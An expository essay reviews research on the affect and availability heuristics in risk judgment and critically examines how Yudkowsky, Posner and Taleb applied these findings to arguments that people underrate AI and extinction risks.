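The replicators also objected that the original analysis treated each person's ratings of three technologies as independent evidence, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other. They therefore used a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between technologies, and adjusted for the ratings people gave before reading. The next table shows how much the unmentioned rating changed on the ten-point scale, averaged across both countries.

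| People read that | Unmentioned rating | Prediction | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth was that people who read that a technology had little benefit would rate its risk higher. They rated it very slightly lower, which the replicators treat as no effect. They had taken in the information, since they lowered their ratings of benefit considerably. The same prediction had failed for two of three technologies in 2000, so this failure is probably not an accident of the new samples.

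The replicators offer several explanations. A passage about low benefits may stir less feeling than one about risk. People may also pay more attention to risks than to benefits. Or they may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous, so learning that a technology is of little use would give them no reason to think it riskier. This last explanation relies on the same real-world relation between risk and benefit that made the ratings puzzling. If it is right, people use some knowledge of that relation as well as feeling.

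The replicators also asked the American participants how pleasant or unpleasant they felt at the time. The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was somewhat stronger among people in a pleasant mood (p = 0.025). Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues had reported in 2014 that a bad mood strengthens it. Few of the replicators' participants were in a bad mood, so their data can't show whether that is true. A general mood is also different from a feeling about nuclear power.

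In an unplanned analysis, the replicators found that the change in the rating the passage did not address depended on how much people changed the rating it did address. A single feeling influencing both ratings could produce this, but so could reasoning directly from risk to benefit. The replicators say their results do not show that feeling is the cause.

### Separate raters and cognitive ability

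If the same person rates both risk and benefit, the second answer may be an attempt to be consistent with the first. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*. They analysed answers from 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35 about 64 everyday activities; 195 people rated only risks, 193 only benefits and 187 both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.85 for people who rated both and −0.86 when different people supplied the two ratings.

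The inverse relation thus does not depend on asking one person both questions. Fox-Glassman and Weber also had different people rate risks and benefits, which makes the contrast with their near-zero correlation more striking. The choice of activities probably explains much of the difference. Skagerlund and colleagues printed the ratings from a second group, who answered nearly the same questionnaire. The four activities rated riskiest were taking ecstasy, taking cocaine, smoking and shoplifting, and the safest were reading, resting and drinking water. Three of the four riskiest are illegal, so they are the kind of activity that Finucane and colleagues argue society bans. A list like this would produce a negative correlation even if everyone judged risks and benefits accurately.

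The activities on the 1978 list include police work, fire fighting and surgery, which are both dangerous and useful. The instructions may also matter, because participants in 1978 and 2013 were explicitly told to ignore benefits when rating risks, or risks when rating benefits, while Skagerlund and colleagues asked for people's subjective attitude.

Within types of activity, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit ranged from −0.92 for health to −0.35 for recreation, where many activities, such as playing chess, have little obvious risk or benefit. Among people who rated both risk and benefit, the correlation across each person's 64 pairs of ratings averaged −0.50. Skagerlund and colleagues used each person's correlation as an index of how much that person relies on feeling. That interpretation is generous, because someone who rated all 64 activities accurately might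 also get a negative correlation.

They then tested whether the index correlated with mental ability in 41 students at Linköping University. One measure was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

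Students who did better on this test had a weaker inverse relation (correlation 0.44). General intelligence (0.47), numeracy and arithmetic were also related to the index, but working memory and the ability to ignore distractions were not. After controlling for intelligence, the researchers found that cognitive reflection was still related to the index (0.32, p = 0.043), but numeracy and arithmetic were not. The researchers concluded that people who resist their first response rely less on feeling.

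However, the published correlations do not establish whether cognitive reflection or intelligence is the ability that matters. If one controls for cognitive reflection instead, intelligence still has a correlation of about 0.34 with the index. With only 41 students and many tests, a p-value of 0.043 is also weak evidence, and the researchers urge caution.

### What nobody has repeated

Skagerlund and colleagues say their result on cognitive reflection supports the time-pressure experiment, since both suggest that careful thought weakens the inverse relation. But they compared people of different ability and set no time limit, and the replicators repeated only the information experiment. The direct evidence that haste strengthens the relation still comes only from the experiment on 54 Australian students. A larger repeat would cost little, and it should compare different people's ratings of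 the same item, where the original effect was clearest.

The replicators also tested only the three technologies from the 2000 study, which people already had opinions about. They mention a 2014 experiment by King and Slovic that used a similar method with new consumer products, and a 2019 study by Raue and colleagues that did not find the inverse relation. It is therefore less certain how far the effect extends to things people know little about than how strong it is for nuclear power.

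Neither the original researchers nor the replicators asked people how they felt about each technology before and after reading. They inferred a change in feeling from the changes in risk and benefit ratings that it was supposed to explain. A more direct approach is to change the feeling without giving any information about risk or benefit. In 2006, Keller and colleagues came closer to this when they showed people photographs of houses in flooded areas, and people then rated the risk of flooding higher. But the photographs also make a flood easier to imagine, so availability could explain the result too.

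## Other explanations of the inverse relation

Nobody measured how participants in the information experiments felt, so anything else that links judged risk to judged benefit could have produced the results. The inverse relation might come from averaging, a loose reading of the questions, an unemotional opinion, sensible inference, trust in institutions or a wish to please the experimenter.

### Averages and individual people

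The strongest correlations, such as the −0.85 in Skagerlund and colleagues' survey, are between activities' average ratings of risk and benefit. Such a correlation can appear even if no individual thinks that riskier things are less useful. The invented ratings below use a scale from 1 to 7, and each cell gives a person's rating of risk, then of benefit.

| | Bicycles | Pesticides | Fireworks | Correlation |
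|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 4, 7 | 2, 1 | 6, 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0, 6.0 | 3.7, 4.0 | 4.3, 2.0 | −1 |

Ben thinks fireworks are dangerous and pesticides are safe, but he thinks they are equally useless. Anna and Carla think fireworks are the least useful of the three but not the most dangerous. The averages show a perfect inverse relation because they combine Ben's opinion of the risks with Anna's and Carla's opinions of the benefits, and vice versa.

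Individual people do show the inverse relation. In the time-pressure experiment by Finucane and colleagues, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was negative for 27 of the 28 students with a time limit and 22 of the 26 without one. Skagerlund and colleagues tested 41 university students, and all but three had a significant negative correlation, with values ranging from −0.04 to −0.86 across the whole group.

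The averages still exaggerate the relation. In the Swedish survey, the average person's correlation was −0.50, while the correlation of the averaged ratings was −0.85. This gap would arise if each person's ratings mixed a view that everyone shares with personal quirks, since averaging almost 200 people removes the quirks. If the shared view accounts for a fraction s of the variation in one person's ratings, and the quirks are unrelated to each other, the person's correlation is s times the correlation of the averages. Here s would be 0.50 / 0.85, or about 0.59.

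### What people mean by "beneficial"

On the net-balance account, people asked to rate the benefit of pesticides report the good that pesticides do minus the harm, and people asked to rate the risk report the harm minus the good.

People would not have to subtract much to produce the inverse relation. Suppose that their private estimates of the good (b) and the harm (h) vary independently and by the same amount. If they report b − kh as the benefit and h − kb as the risk, the correlation between their answers is

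−2k / (1 + k²)

With k = 1, people subtract all of the risk from the benefit and all of the benefit from the risk, and the correlation is −1. With k = ¼, the correlation is −0.47, about as strong as for the average Swede.

Finucane and colleagues took the somewhat stronger relation under time pressure as evidence against subtraction, since subtraction takes thought. They argued that time pressure should make people rely more on feeling, because it arouses them and watching the clock uses up attention. But people with less attention may also fail to notice that the question is about benefits alone, and so give an overall judgment without feeling anything.

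The information experiment is a better test. If people subtract benefits when they judge risk, they should rate a technology as riskier after learning that it is of little use, but in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* they did not. If they subtract risks only when they judge benefit, learning that a technology is very useful should not affect their ratings of its risk, but it lowered them. Neither version of subtraction fits all the results, and neither does the affect heuristic, which also predicts higher risk ratings after people learn that benefits are low.

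Vague questions probably encourage people to judge a hazard as a whole. Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, report four studies in which people judged either the general or the specific risks and benefits of hazards ranging from investments to stem cell research. People's feelings about a hazard guided their general judgments but not their specific ones. In *Zależność odwrotna*, an article in Polish, Sokołowska and Śleboda report that feelings also influenced the general judgments of laypeople who assessed five ways of producing energy.

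Affect theorists can say that people fall back on an overall impression when a question gives them little to work with, but the finding fits subtraction equally well. It also fits a simpler idea the replicators mention, that people take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". On any of these accounts, liking should affect judgments of frequency less than judgments of riskiness, because how many people die of something in a year is a specific question. That would agree with the Swiss finding that dread hardly predicted which cancers students thought most common.

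### Opinions without feeling

A person can have a low opinion of pesticides without feeling any emotion about them. If that opinion leads the person to rate the benefits of pesticides lower and the risks higher, the inverse relation results from attitudes in general, not specifically from emotion.

Finucane and colleagues partly avoid this objection by defining "affect" to cover both a feeling that a person experiences, such as happiness, and the goodness or badness that a person associates with a thing. Under this wider definition, the man's unemotional dislike is affect too. The wider definition makes the theory easier to confirm but less distinctive. Much of the evidence supports the theory only in this wider sense. For example, Sleboda and Lagerkvist, in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, measured affect by asking people for their general attitude to each technology on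 a scale from 0 to 100.

The method of the music experiment on assertiveness could test whether the inverse relation comes from feeling or from unemotional opinion. Some participants would rate nuclear power while believing that background music was making them uneasy. If unease produces the relation, these participants should discount their unease, and their ratings of risk and benefit should become less closely related. The relation should not weaken if it comes from an unemotional opinion.

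The explanation that raters wanted to be consistent is easier to test. In the time-pressure experiment, the students rated all 23 items on one scale, then rated them on the other in a new random order, so few could have remembered their earlier answers. In Skagerlund and colleagues' study, different people used each scale, so no one had an earlier answer to match, yet the average ratings showed the same correlation.

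But ratings from separate people can't show how much consistency strengthens the link between one person's ratings of risk and benefit. In the replication of the information experiment, people rated the risk and benefit of each technology one after the other, both before and after reading, so consistency may have enlarged the effect.

### Fear, anger and plain dislike

If feelings do guide judgments of risk, it may matter which feelings. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so a mental tag that records only good or bad would make frightened people and angry people judge alike. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2001 that fear should make people see more risk, because it goes with uncertainty and lack of control, and that anger should make them see less, because it goes with certainty and control.

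Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the results existed. The theory's predictions held for optimism about future events in general, about positive events and about ambiguous ones, but failed for optimism about negative events and for preferences for taking or avoiding risks. The researchers also added hope, a pleasant emotion that, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control, and found no support for the theory's predictions about it.

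These results suggest that a simple good-or-bad feeling does not account for all judgments about the future. However, they do not support a separate role for fear and anger in judging bad events, the judgments that matter for lethal risk. They also concern how fearful or angry people tend to be, whereas the affect heuristic concerns the feeling that a particular hazard arouses. For example, a habitually angry person may feel nothing about food preservatives.

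### Sensible inference

People may also infer a technology's benefits from its risks. For example, they may reason that a dangerous product would not still be on sale unless it were very useful. This reasoning should lead them to judge riskier products more beneficial, so it cannot explain the inverse relation.

Reasoning about a manufacturer's competence would produce the inverse relation. A competent manufacturer tends to make products that work well and are safe, so a report of accidents is some evidence that the product is poor in other ways. Readers may also infer lower benefits from the passage on Chernobyl without considering the manufacturer, since a wrecked reactor produces no electricity. These inferences weaken Finucane and colleagues' assumption that news about risk gives an analytical reader no reason to change an opinion of benefit.

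People who enjoy thinking should show the inverse relation less than others if it comes from a mental shortcut, and at least as much if it comes from reasoning. Sleboda and Lagerkvist expected them to show it less. They asked 3,228 Swedes to rate the harms and benefits of five technologies on a scale from 1 to 11, and to respond to 30 statements about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They compared the 500 people who scored lowest on those statements with the 635 who scored highest. The table shows the correlation between perceived harm and perceived benefit to humans.

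| Technology | Enjoy thinking least | Enjoy thinking most |
|---|---|---|
| Gene technology for plant breeding | 0.36 | −0.51 |
| Gene technology for stem cells | 0.44 | −0.50 |
| Pesticides | 0.42 | −0.39 |
| Food additives | 0.42 | −0.49 |
| Vaccination | 0.34 | −0.60 |

The participants who most enjoyed thinking showed a clear inverse relation for every technology, while the others showed the opposite. Real differences between technologies cannot explain this, because each correlation is calculated across different people's ratings of the same technology.

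The positive correlations may only reflect how people fill in questionnaires. The group that least enjoyed thinking gave average ratings between 6.4 and 7.5 to everything, close to the middle of the scale. If these people had few opinions about the technologies, and some tended to choose higher numbers than others, their ratings of harm and benefit would rise together. The other group's averages ranged from 3.5 to 8.7, as expected of people with definite views. The inverse relation in this survey therefore seems to appear only among people who have formed an opinion, which fits poorly with the idea that people use the affect heuristic to avoid thinking.

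Skagerlund and colleagues' result on cognitive reflection is in the opposite direction, but it came from only 41 students. They tested whether people could resist tempting wrong answers to problems, while Sleboda and Lagerkvist asked people how much they enjoy thinking. These traits are at best related, so the two results may not be comparable.

Experts provide another test because people who know the facts about a hazard don't need to infer its benefits from its risks. Sokolowska and Sleboda found that technical expertise helped people avoid simplified judgments when a hazard's consequences were scientifically well understood. Experts were still prone to the inverse relation for new and poorly understood hazards, such as stem cell research. Sleboda and Lagerkvist cite some studies in which experts and the public judged hazards such as nuclear power and X-rays differently, and others that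 found no difference.

Either inference or feeling could explain this pattern, since each would matter most when facts are scarce. The pattern also suggests that specialists' judgments of an unprecedented risk could be tied to their opinion of the technology, much as other people's are.

### Trust in institutions

Most people cannot check for themselves whether genetically modified (GM) food is safe or improves harvests, so they rely on companies, scientists and regulators. Someone who trusts these sources will tend to believe that the food is both useful and safe, and someone who distrusts them will doubt both claims.

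Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, turned this idea into a causal model of why people accept gene technology. In the model, trust in the institutions that use the technology raises its perceived benefit and lowers its perceived risk, and those two perceptions determine whether people accept it. Siegrist tested the model on answers from 1,001 Swiss citizens.

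A single survey can rarely settle which way such causes run, because people who dislike GM food may distrust anyone who defends it. But the sizes of the correlations provide some evidence. Suppose trust correlates at 0.6 with perceived benefit and at −0.6 with perceived risk. If trust is the only link between risk and benefit, they should correlate at 0.6 × −0.6, or −0.36. If an overall attitude shapes all three answers, and correlates at about 0.77 with trust and benefit and −0.77 with risk, then risk and benefit will correlate at about −0.6. A survey that found −0.6 would count against trust as the only source, although a poor measure of trust could produce the same result.

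Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of British data on GM food. They concluded that trust in regulation was an expression of how acceptable people found the food, not a cause of it. A general evaluation, which they called affect, accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reached a similar conclusion about sources of information. People's attitudes to GM food seemed to determine how far they trusted a source, and their trust did not seem to affect how they reacted to its information.

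The affect theorists' explanation is the stronger one for GM food. But GM food was controversial in Britain, and many respondents probably already had firm opinions about it. People hearing of a technology for the first time have no attitude to it yet, and may judge it mainly by how much they trust whoever describes it.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants in the information experiment could easily see the purpose of the one-sided passages, and some may have changed their answers to please the researchers.

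Participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted would easily explain a change in the rating that the passage was about. To produce the inverse relation, though, participants would also have to guess that the researchers wanted the other rating to move the opposite way. The students in the original experiment do not seem to have answered to please the researchers, since the passages moved even the rating they addressed in the intended direction only about half the time. If the students had been guessing, they should also have raised their ratings of risk after reading that a technology was of little use, but they did not.

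Participants would have less room to guess the study's purpose if each read one passage and then rated only the attribute it left out. Skagerlund and colleagues used separate raters, which already guards against such guessing for the correlation across activities, because a person who rates only risks cannot tell that the study is also about benefits.

### Which explanations remain

The experiments found the relation in nearly every individual, so it is not a product of averaging across people. They also show that the correlation across activities can arise without consistency or guesswork, although either could have enlarged the effect of the one-sided passages. The evidence on GM food suggests that trust is more likely a result of people's attitudes than their cause, at least for a familiar controversy.

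No experiment described here rules out the possibility that people rely on an unemotional attitude, infer a technology's quality from its safety, or answer with an overall verdict on it. Any of these could operate alongside feeling. Like the affect heuristic, they also predict, for a disaster that has never happened, much the same result, that people who think well of a technology will consider it less risky.

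Each explanation implies a different way to change those people's minds. If their judgments come from a feeling, a disturbing picture might be enough. If they infer safety from quality, they would need evidence that a useful, well-made thing can still be dangerous. If they are giving an overall verdict, they may only need to be asked a more specific question.

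## How AI risk writers of the 2000s used these findings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used both heuristics to explain why people pay little attention to dangers that could destroy humanity. He suggested that people underrate the chance of extinction because humanity has never experienced it, and that people who expect great benefits from a technology tend to overlook its risks.

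In June 2006 he announced drafts of two chapters, one on biases in judgment and one on AI, for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In his message, *Two draft papers* (2006), he recommended reading the chapter on biases first. Two other writers had recently made similar arguments about catastrophes in general.

### Posner and Taleb

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that society does too little about disasters that could kill much of humanity. He thought people struggle to take an event seriously when there is no historical record of how often it happens. His explanation could mean that no example comes to mind, or only that people have no figures to go on.

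AI was a minor topic for Posner. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) identifies four main risks that Posner examined: asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) was disappointed that Posner gave so little attention to AI.

Baruch Fischhoff, a co-author of the 1978 study of death estimates, reviewed Posner's book in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005). He was uneasy about its use of psychology, because Posner often reached conclusions that didn't match Fischhoff's reading of the research and gave equal weight to sources of very different quality.

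According to Yudkowsky, the former trader Nassim Taleb argued in 2005 that people fail to guard against rare events with huge effects mainly because of two biases, availability and hindsight bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an investment that has a 98 percent chance of earning $10 and a 2 percent chance of losing $1,000. It loses about $10 on average, but someone who makes it 20 times has a 67 percent chance of never losing money. The cases he takes from Taleb are financial. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost more than $500 million in a single day, when markets behaved in a way that was practically impossible under its model.

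### From death estimates to floods to extinction

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky introduces availability with the letter study, using R as his example, and then describes the 1978 study of death estimates.

Yudkowsky then notes that people refuse to buy flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Kates found that managers on flood plains did not worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. Ian Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees make people feel safe, so they take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rises even though floods become rarer. Yudkowsky infers from this evidence that most people treat the small hazards they have experienced as an upper limit on what could happen. He concludes that people may tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction, since it has never happened.

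The 1978 data alone would suggest that people overestimate the risk of extinction, because they overestimated the rarest causes of death most, and extinction is rarer than any of them. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his flood evidence, which concerns larger versions of a disaster people had already seen.

Availability could explain both results if it matters whether people can recall any examples at all. People overestimate tornado deaths because they can recall some from newspapers, but nobody can recall a past human extinction. Yudkowsky put this more bluntly in his blog post *Availability* (2007), writing that people do not recall events that have never happened and so give them a probability of zero.

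But people do not always treat a lack of examples this way. The Swiss students in Pachur and colleagues' study gave estimates above zero for causes of death even when they knew no victims. Shrinkage toward a typical value should raise estimates for extinction too.

The post and the chapter also rely on the same few sentences about floods, which Yudkowsky credits to Kates's 1962 monograph in the chapter and to a 1993 article by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in the post. A commenter on the post suggested that damage rises after people build dams because they put more buildings on the flood plain, and that the economic gains may well outweigh the damage. If so, people who build there are not necessarily underestimating the risk.

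### How robust the results were

Yudkowsky expected some readers to doubt the experiments, and told them that researchers had already tried the obvious manipulations and found the results robust. In his chapter on AI, Yudkowsky (2006) went further and wrote that "cognitive biases are settled science".

This claim was too strong for Yudkowsky's main examples of availability even at the time. Sedlmeier and colleagues had published their evidence against the standard explanation of the letter study eight years earlier. In 2005, Hertwig and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had tested specific predictions from availability about causes of death. In the later replication by Ebersole and colleagues, participants split evenly on R, the letter Yudkowsky used.

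He also overstated the results of the affect experiments. He wrote that time pressure "greatly increased" the inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit, but the difference for the average person was small enough to be due to chance. He also reported that information about low benefits made people see more risk, but this mostly did not happen in either the original experiment or the replication.

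He also wrote that people judged accidents to cause as many deaths as disease, but this was right about only some of the participants. A reader who checked the 1978 article found that the students had put deaths from disease at 1.6 times those from accidents, while the League of Women Voters members had put them at 11.6 times, fairly close to the true ratio of 15.4.

The results that have held up best are that people underestimate how much the death tolls of common and rare causes differ, and that they judge things they see as risky to be less beneficial. The argument about extinction also depends on a particular explanation of these results, which was much less settled.

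### How Yudkowsky explained mistakes about AI

In the companion chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky explains people's mistakes about AI in other ways. He argues that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

One reason is that people imagine other minds as human. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to give Uncomp human limits. Another reason is that the word "intelligence" makes people think of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary person. Yudkowsky thinks they should consider the much larger difference between humans and other animals, and that because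 they don't, they underestimate what a more intelligent machine could do.

In both cases, people go wrong by relying on the examples of intelligence they know. This is a different problem from having no examples, and more stories about human-like machines could make it worse.

In the blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people dismiss predictions that break familiar patterns. His examples of absurd-sounding things include thinking machines, unscrambling eggs and dead people coming back to life. He added that rejecting predictions because they sound absurd has historically been a very poor way to forecast the future. A commenter objected that he had counted only the absurd-sounding things that later happened, and said that about half the predictions on a list from 1900 had turned out right or nearly so.

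Later writers applied the availability argument to AI more directly. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), which draws on the writer Bryan Walsh, lists AI among dangers that people ignore partly because of the availability heuristic. *Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats Yudkowsky's sentences about flood plains almost word for word in a list of biases in judging extinction risks.

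### Films as examples

Yudkowsky's best-known application of availability to AI concerns films. He noticed that journalists writing about AI often cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he writes that more than half the time, when he brings up advanced AI, people first compare it to *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

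He argues that people treat these films as though they were historical cases, asking whether the same thing will happen again when they should ask whether there is any reason to expect it. He does not think that viewers believe the films, since nobody hid in a shelter on the 1997 date of the nuclear war in *Terminator*.

He also thinks films give people the wrong examples. Stories need a struggle, so films show robot armies that people can fight, and the heroes usually save the world. He quotes Bostrom's remark that films do not show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because that would not be much fun to watch. Viewers might therefore overestimate the chance of a war against robots and underestimate the chance of a sudden disaster that kills everyone.

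That is plausible, but he offers no experiment on films about AI. He cites evidence that a single word or number can shift people's estimates, and argues that two hours of film should shift them more. The Swiss study, in which deaths remembered from news and fiction did not skew people's estimates, gives some reason to doubt this.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the 2000s texts suggest this argument:

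1. People judge how probable something is by how easily instances of it come to mind.
2. Unprecedented disasters supply no instances.
3. People therefore judge these disasters to be less probable than they are.
4. That is why society does little to prevent them.

None of these writers defended the whole argument in exactly this form. Yudkowsky wrote only that people "may tend" to underestimate extinction, and he listed the lack of remembered extinctions as one of many possible reasons for inaction. Later writers often simplify the argument this way, and each step has its own problems.

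In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the link between newspaper coverage and death estimates could have more than one explanation. Newspapers might make murders easier to remember, or they might report murders more because murders are vivid. He concluded that availability, the tendency to judge probability by the instances one can recall, was at work in either case. But that does not follow if editors print what readers already consider important. Better evidence for availability is that people rely on the deaths they can recall among their acquaintances, which helps them very little when they judge the risk of extinction.

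People have no memories of unprecedented disasters, but they can imagine them. The published chapter has a footnote, absent from the 2006 draft, on a volcanic eruption around 73,000 BCE that may have left only a few thousand people alive. Even if it did, nobody remembers it, because it happened before people could write. But Fischhoff remarked that Posner's catastrophes are easy to picture because disaster films have shown so many of them. Posner wanted to move the discussion out of "movie theater lobbies" and into Congress, which suggests that the public had already heard of these dangers.

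Imagined instances could make people overestimate a risk, as Tversky and Kahneman suggested about films of nuclear war. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a similar effect in a 1993 study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. One group was willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance covering the flight home, while another would pay only $7.44 to cover the entire trip, including that flight. Yudkowsky concludes that specific, detailed stories can seem more probable than general ones. By this reasoning, a detailed story of an AI catastrophe should seem more probable than it is.

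The availability heuristic doesn't predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate an unprecedented risk until someone specifies which stories they know and how much they rely on them. An advocate can explain overestimates by pointing to films and underestimates by pointing to the lack of real cases. Because the explanation fits either result, it needs a separate measure of what comes to mind.

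The claim that people underestimate the probability of these disasters requires a figure to compare with their estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues had official statistics. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his chapter on AI that, unlike asteroid strikes, AI catastrophes have no statistics from which to calculate a small yearly probability. Fischhoff called this the weakest link in Posner's argument, asking how anyone can know that we are doing too little about a risk if nobody knows how big it is.

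A lack of past cases can also be good evidence that a danger is small. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our species would have had only about a 5 percent chance of surviving for 300,000 years. Survivors always find that their species has survived, which complicates this reasoning, but it is still sensible to conclude that natural extinction in the next century is very unlikely. This reasoning does not work for AI, because past programs that were too weak to cause a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about more capable ones.

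Yudkowsky gives a better reason to expect underestimation when he discusses multiple possibilities. If there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52 percent, and people tend to guess too low. Humanity could go extinct in many ways, so people may underestimate the total risk even if they judge each danger correctly. This argument does not depend on a lack of examples, but it concerns extinction from all causes, so it does not show that people underestimate the risk from AI.

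He also warned readers against diagnosing a bias before showing that the other person is wrong about the facts. For AI, this means first arguing that the danger is considerable. If that argument succeeds, it is the important point, and the psychology only helps to explain why others missed it.

People can fail to act on a risk that they estimate correctly, so underestimating AI risk may not be the reason society does little about it. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people respond similarly to human deaths, they might know the probability of extinction and still not care much more about it than about a smaller disaster. In another experiment, smoke came under a door into a room. People who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time, but people sitting with two others who deliberately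 ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time.

Incentives also matter. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Taleb points out that the costs of preventing a disaster are easy to calculate, but nobody can tell whether the precaution worked. Posner's chapter on why so little is done has separate sections on cultural, psychological and economic factors, but the reviewer on the Bayesian Investor Blog thought Posner's proposals did little to fix the bad incentives.

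According to Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, engineers had estimated the chance of a flood like the one that hit New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33 percent a year, or almost 10 percent over thirty years. A lack of estimates therefore cannot explain the city's poor preparation, although politicians may still have found such a flood hard to imagine.

Finally, some people have considered the argument that AI is dangerous and rejected it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu dispute the evidence for an AI catastrophe. They have a commercial reason to reject the argument, since they wrote the piece for the website of Mechanize, a company whose critics, they report, expect its work to destroy the world. But they have clearly thought about the argument, so a lack of examples in memory is a poor explanation for their view.

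### Liking a technology and underrating its dangers

Yudkowsky's argument from affect is more closely tied to AI. He says that people usually know little about future technologies, so they are likely to judge them by an overall impression. As evidence, he cites Yoav Ganzach's 2000 study of financial analysts. When analysts knew the stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts. When the stocks were unfamiliar, they tended to expect both high returns and low risk from those they thought were good.

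He then describes his own mistake. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He worried more about engineered viruses, although he expected less benefit from biotechnology. After studying the subject in detail, he held much the same opinion of the benefits, but he now thought that the most beneficial technologies were also the most dangerous. His 2007 post *The Affect Heuristic* describes the same experiments without mentioning AI.

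His account shows that one person's judgments changed as affect theory would predict. It can't show that feeling was the cause, since he may not at first have heard the arguments about AI's dangers. He is also the only person who judged which of his two opinions was correct.

In its general form, the affect argument is that people like AI for its expected benefits, and so underestimate its risk and do too little about it. This argument has an advantage over the availability version because experiments have directly changed people's beliefs about a technology's benefits and measured the effect on judged risk. In the replication by Efendić and colleagues, reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk, though only modestly and for familiar technologies.

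The affect version predicts the direction of bias only for people whose attitude toward AI is known. It predicts that people who dislike AI will overestimate its risks, and surveys would be needed to show whether liking or disliking AI is more common. Liking a technology might also bring an exaggerated fear down to a reasonable level. As with availability, only an independent estimate of the risk could show that people are wrong.

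The argument is stronger as a claim about comparisons between technologies. Yudkowsky assumes that more powerful technologies offer greater benefits and pose greater dangers. If so, people who judge both by one overall impression will tend to rank the most promising technologies as the safest, when they are the most dangerous. This argument does not require an exact probability for any technology, but it depends on Yudkowsky's assumption about technology, which psychological experiments cannot test.

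### A stronger version of the availability argument

The availability argument is also stronger without the claim that people's estimates are too low. When a familiar danger grows, people see signs of it. If deaths from a disease rise, for example, they will know more victims and read more about it. An unprecedented danger may give no such signs until the disaster happens.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe rose from one in a million to one in a hundred over twenty years, while film studios kept making the same kinds of films. People who judge risk by the examples that come to mind would have much the same examples throughout. Their estimates, whether too high or too low at the start, would hardly change in response to the increase.

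This version allows for fiction, since studios choose films based on what audiences enjoy, and viewers can learn little from them about what is likely. It also fits how institutions often respond to disasters. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned box-cutters from aeroplanes. Yudkowsky complained that people had learned to guard against that particular attack but not to prepare for surprises in general.

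Small accidents might warn people that a larger danger is growing. But if Kates was right about the managers on flood plains, people could also treat those accidents as the worst that can happen. Experts may also warn people, and their warnings do not depend on anyone remembering an example.

An experiment could test how much expert warnings affect people's estimates of AI risk. Everyone would read the same story of an AI disaster, but some would also read that specialists consider it very unlikely and others that specialists consider it fairly likely. If the two groups gave nearly the same estimates, that would support the argument that people neglect AI risk because it lacks precedents. If their estimates closely followed the specialists' views, the lack of precedents would matter much less than what people had heard from sources they trust.

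## Do people underrate disasters they have never experienced?

Yudkowsky reasoned from floods to human extinction, and the closest evidence to his argument is research on flood plains, where many people who live beside a river have never seen it flood badly. This research shows fairly clearly that people prepare too little. It shows less clearly that they do so because they think a flood is unlikely, or that they think it unlikely because they can't recall one.

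### Living on a flood plain

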